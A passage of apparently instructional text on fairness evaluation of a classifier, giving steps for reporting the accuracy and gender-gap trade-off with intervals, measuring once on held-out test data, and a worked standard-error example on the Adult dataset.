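5. **Report the whole trade-off curve.** Show the accuracy and the signed gap for every setting, along with the plain model and fixed equal feature weights. Include intervals. For a single setting chosen in advance, a 95% interval extends about 2 standard errors either way, but to cover all 25 settings at once it should extend about 3.1.
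6. **Measure once.** Calculate the final model's accuracy and gaps on the test data and publish them, whatever they are.

For Adult, the nested splits would estimate the gap almost twice as precisely as a single validation set. With 30% of the data set aside for testing, the five left-out parts together contain about 1,160 high-earning women and 6,500 high-earning men, which gives a standard error of about 0.016 instead of 0.029. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the five training sets overlap.

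If the gap on the test set is too large, the developer can change the model, but that test set then becomes validation data. Measuring the new model's gap reliably requires data on new people.
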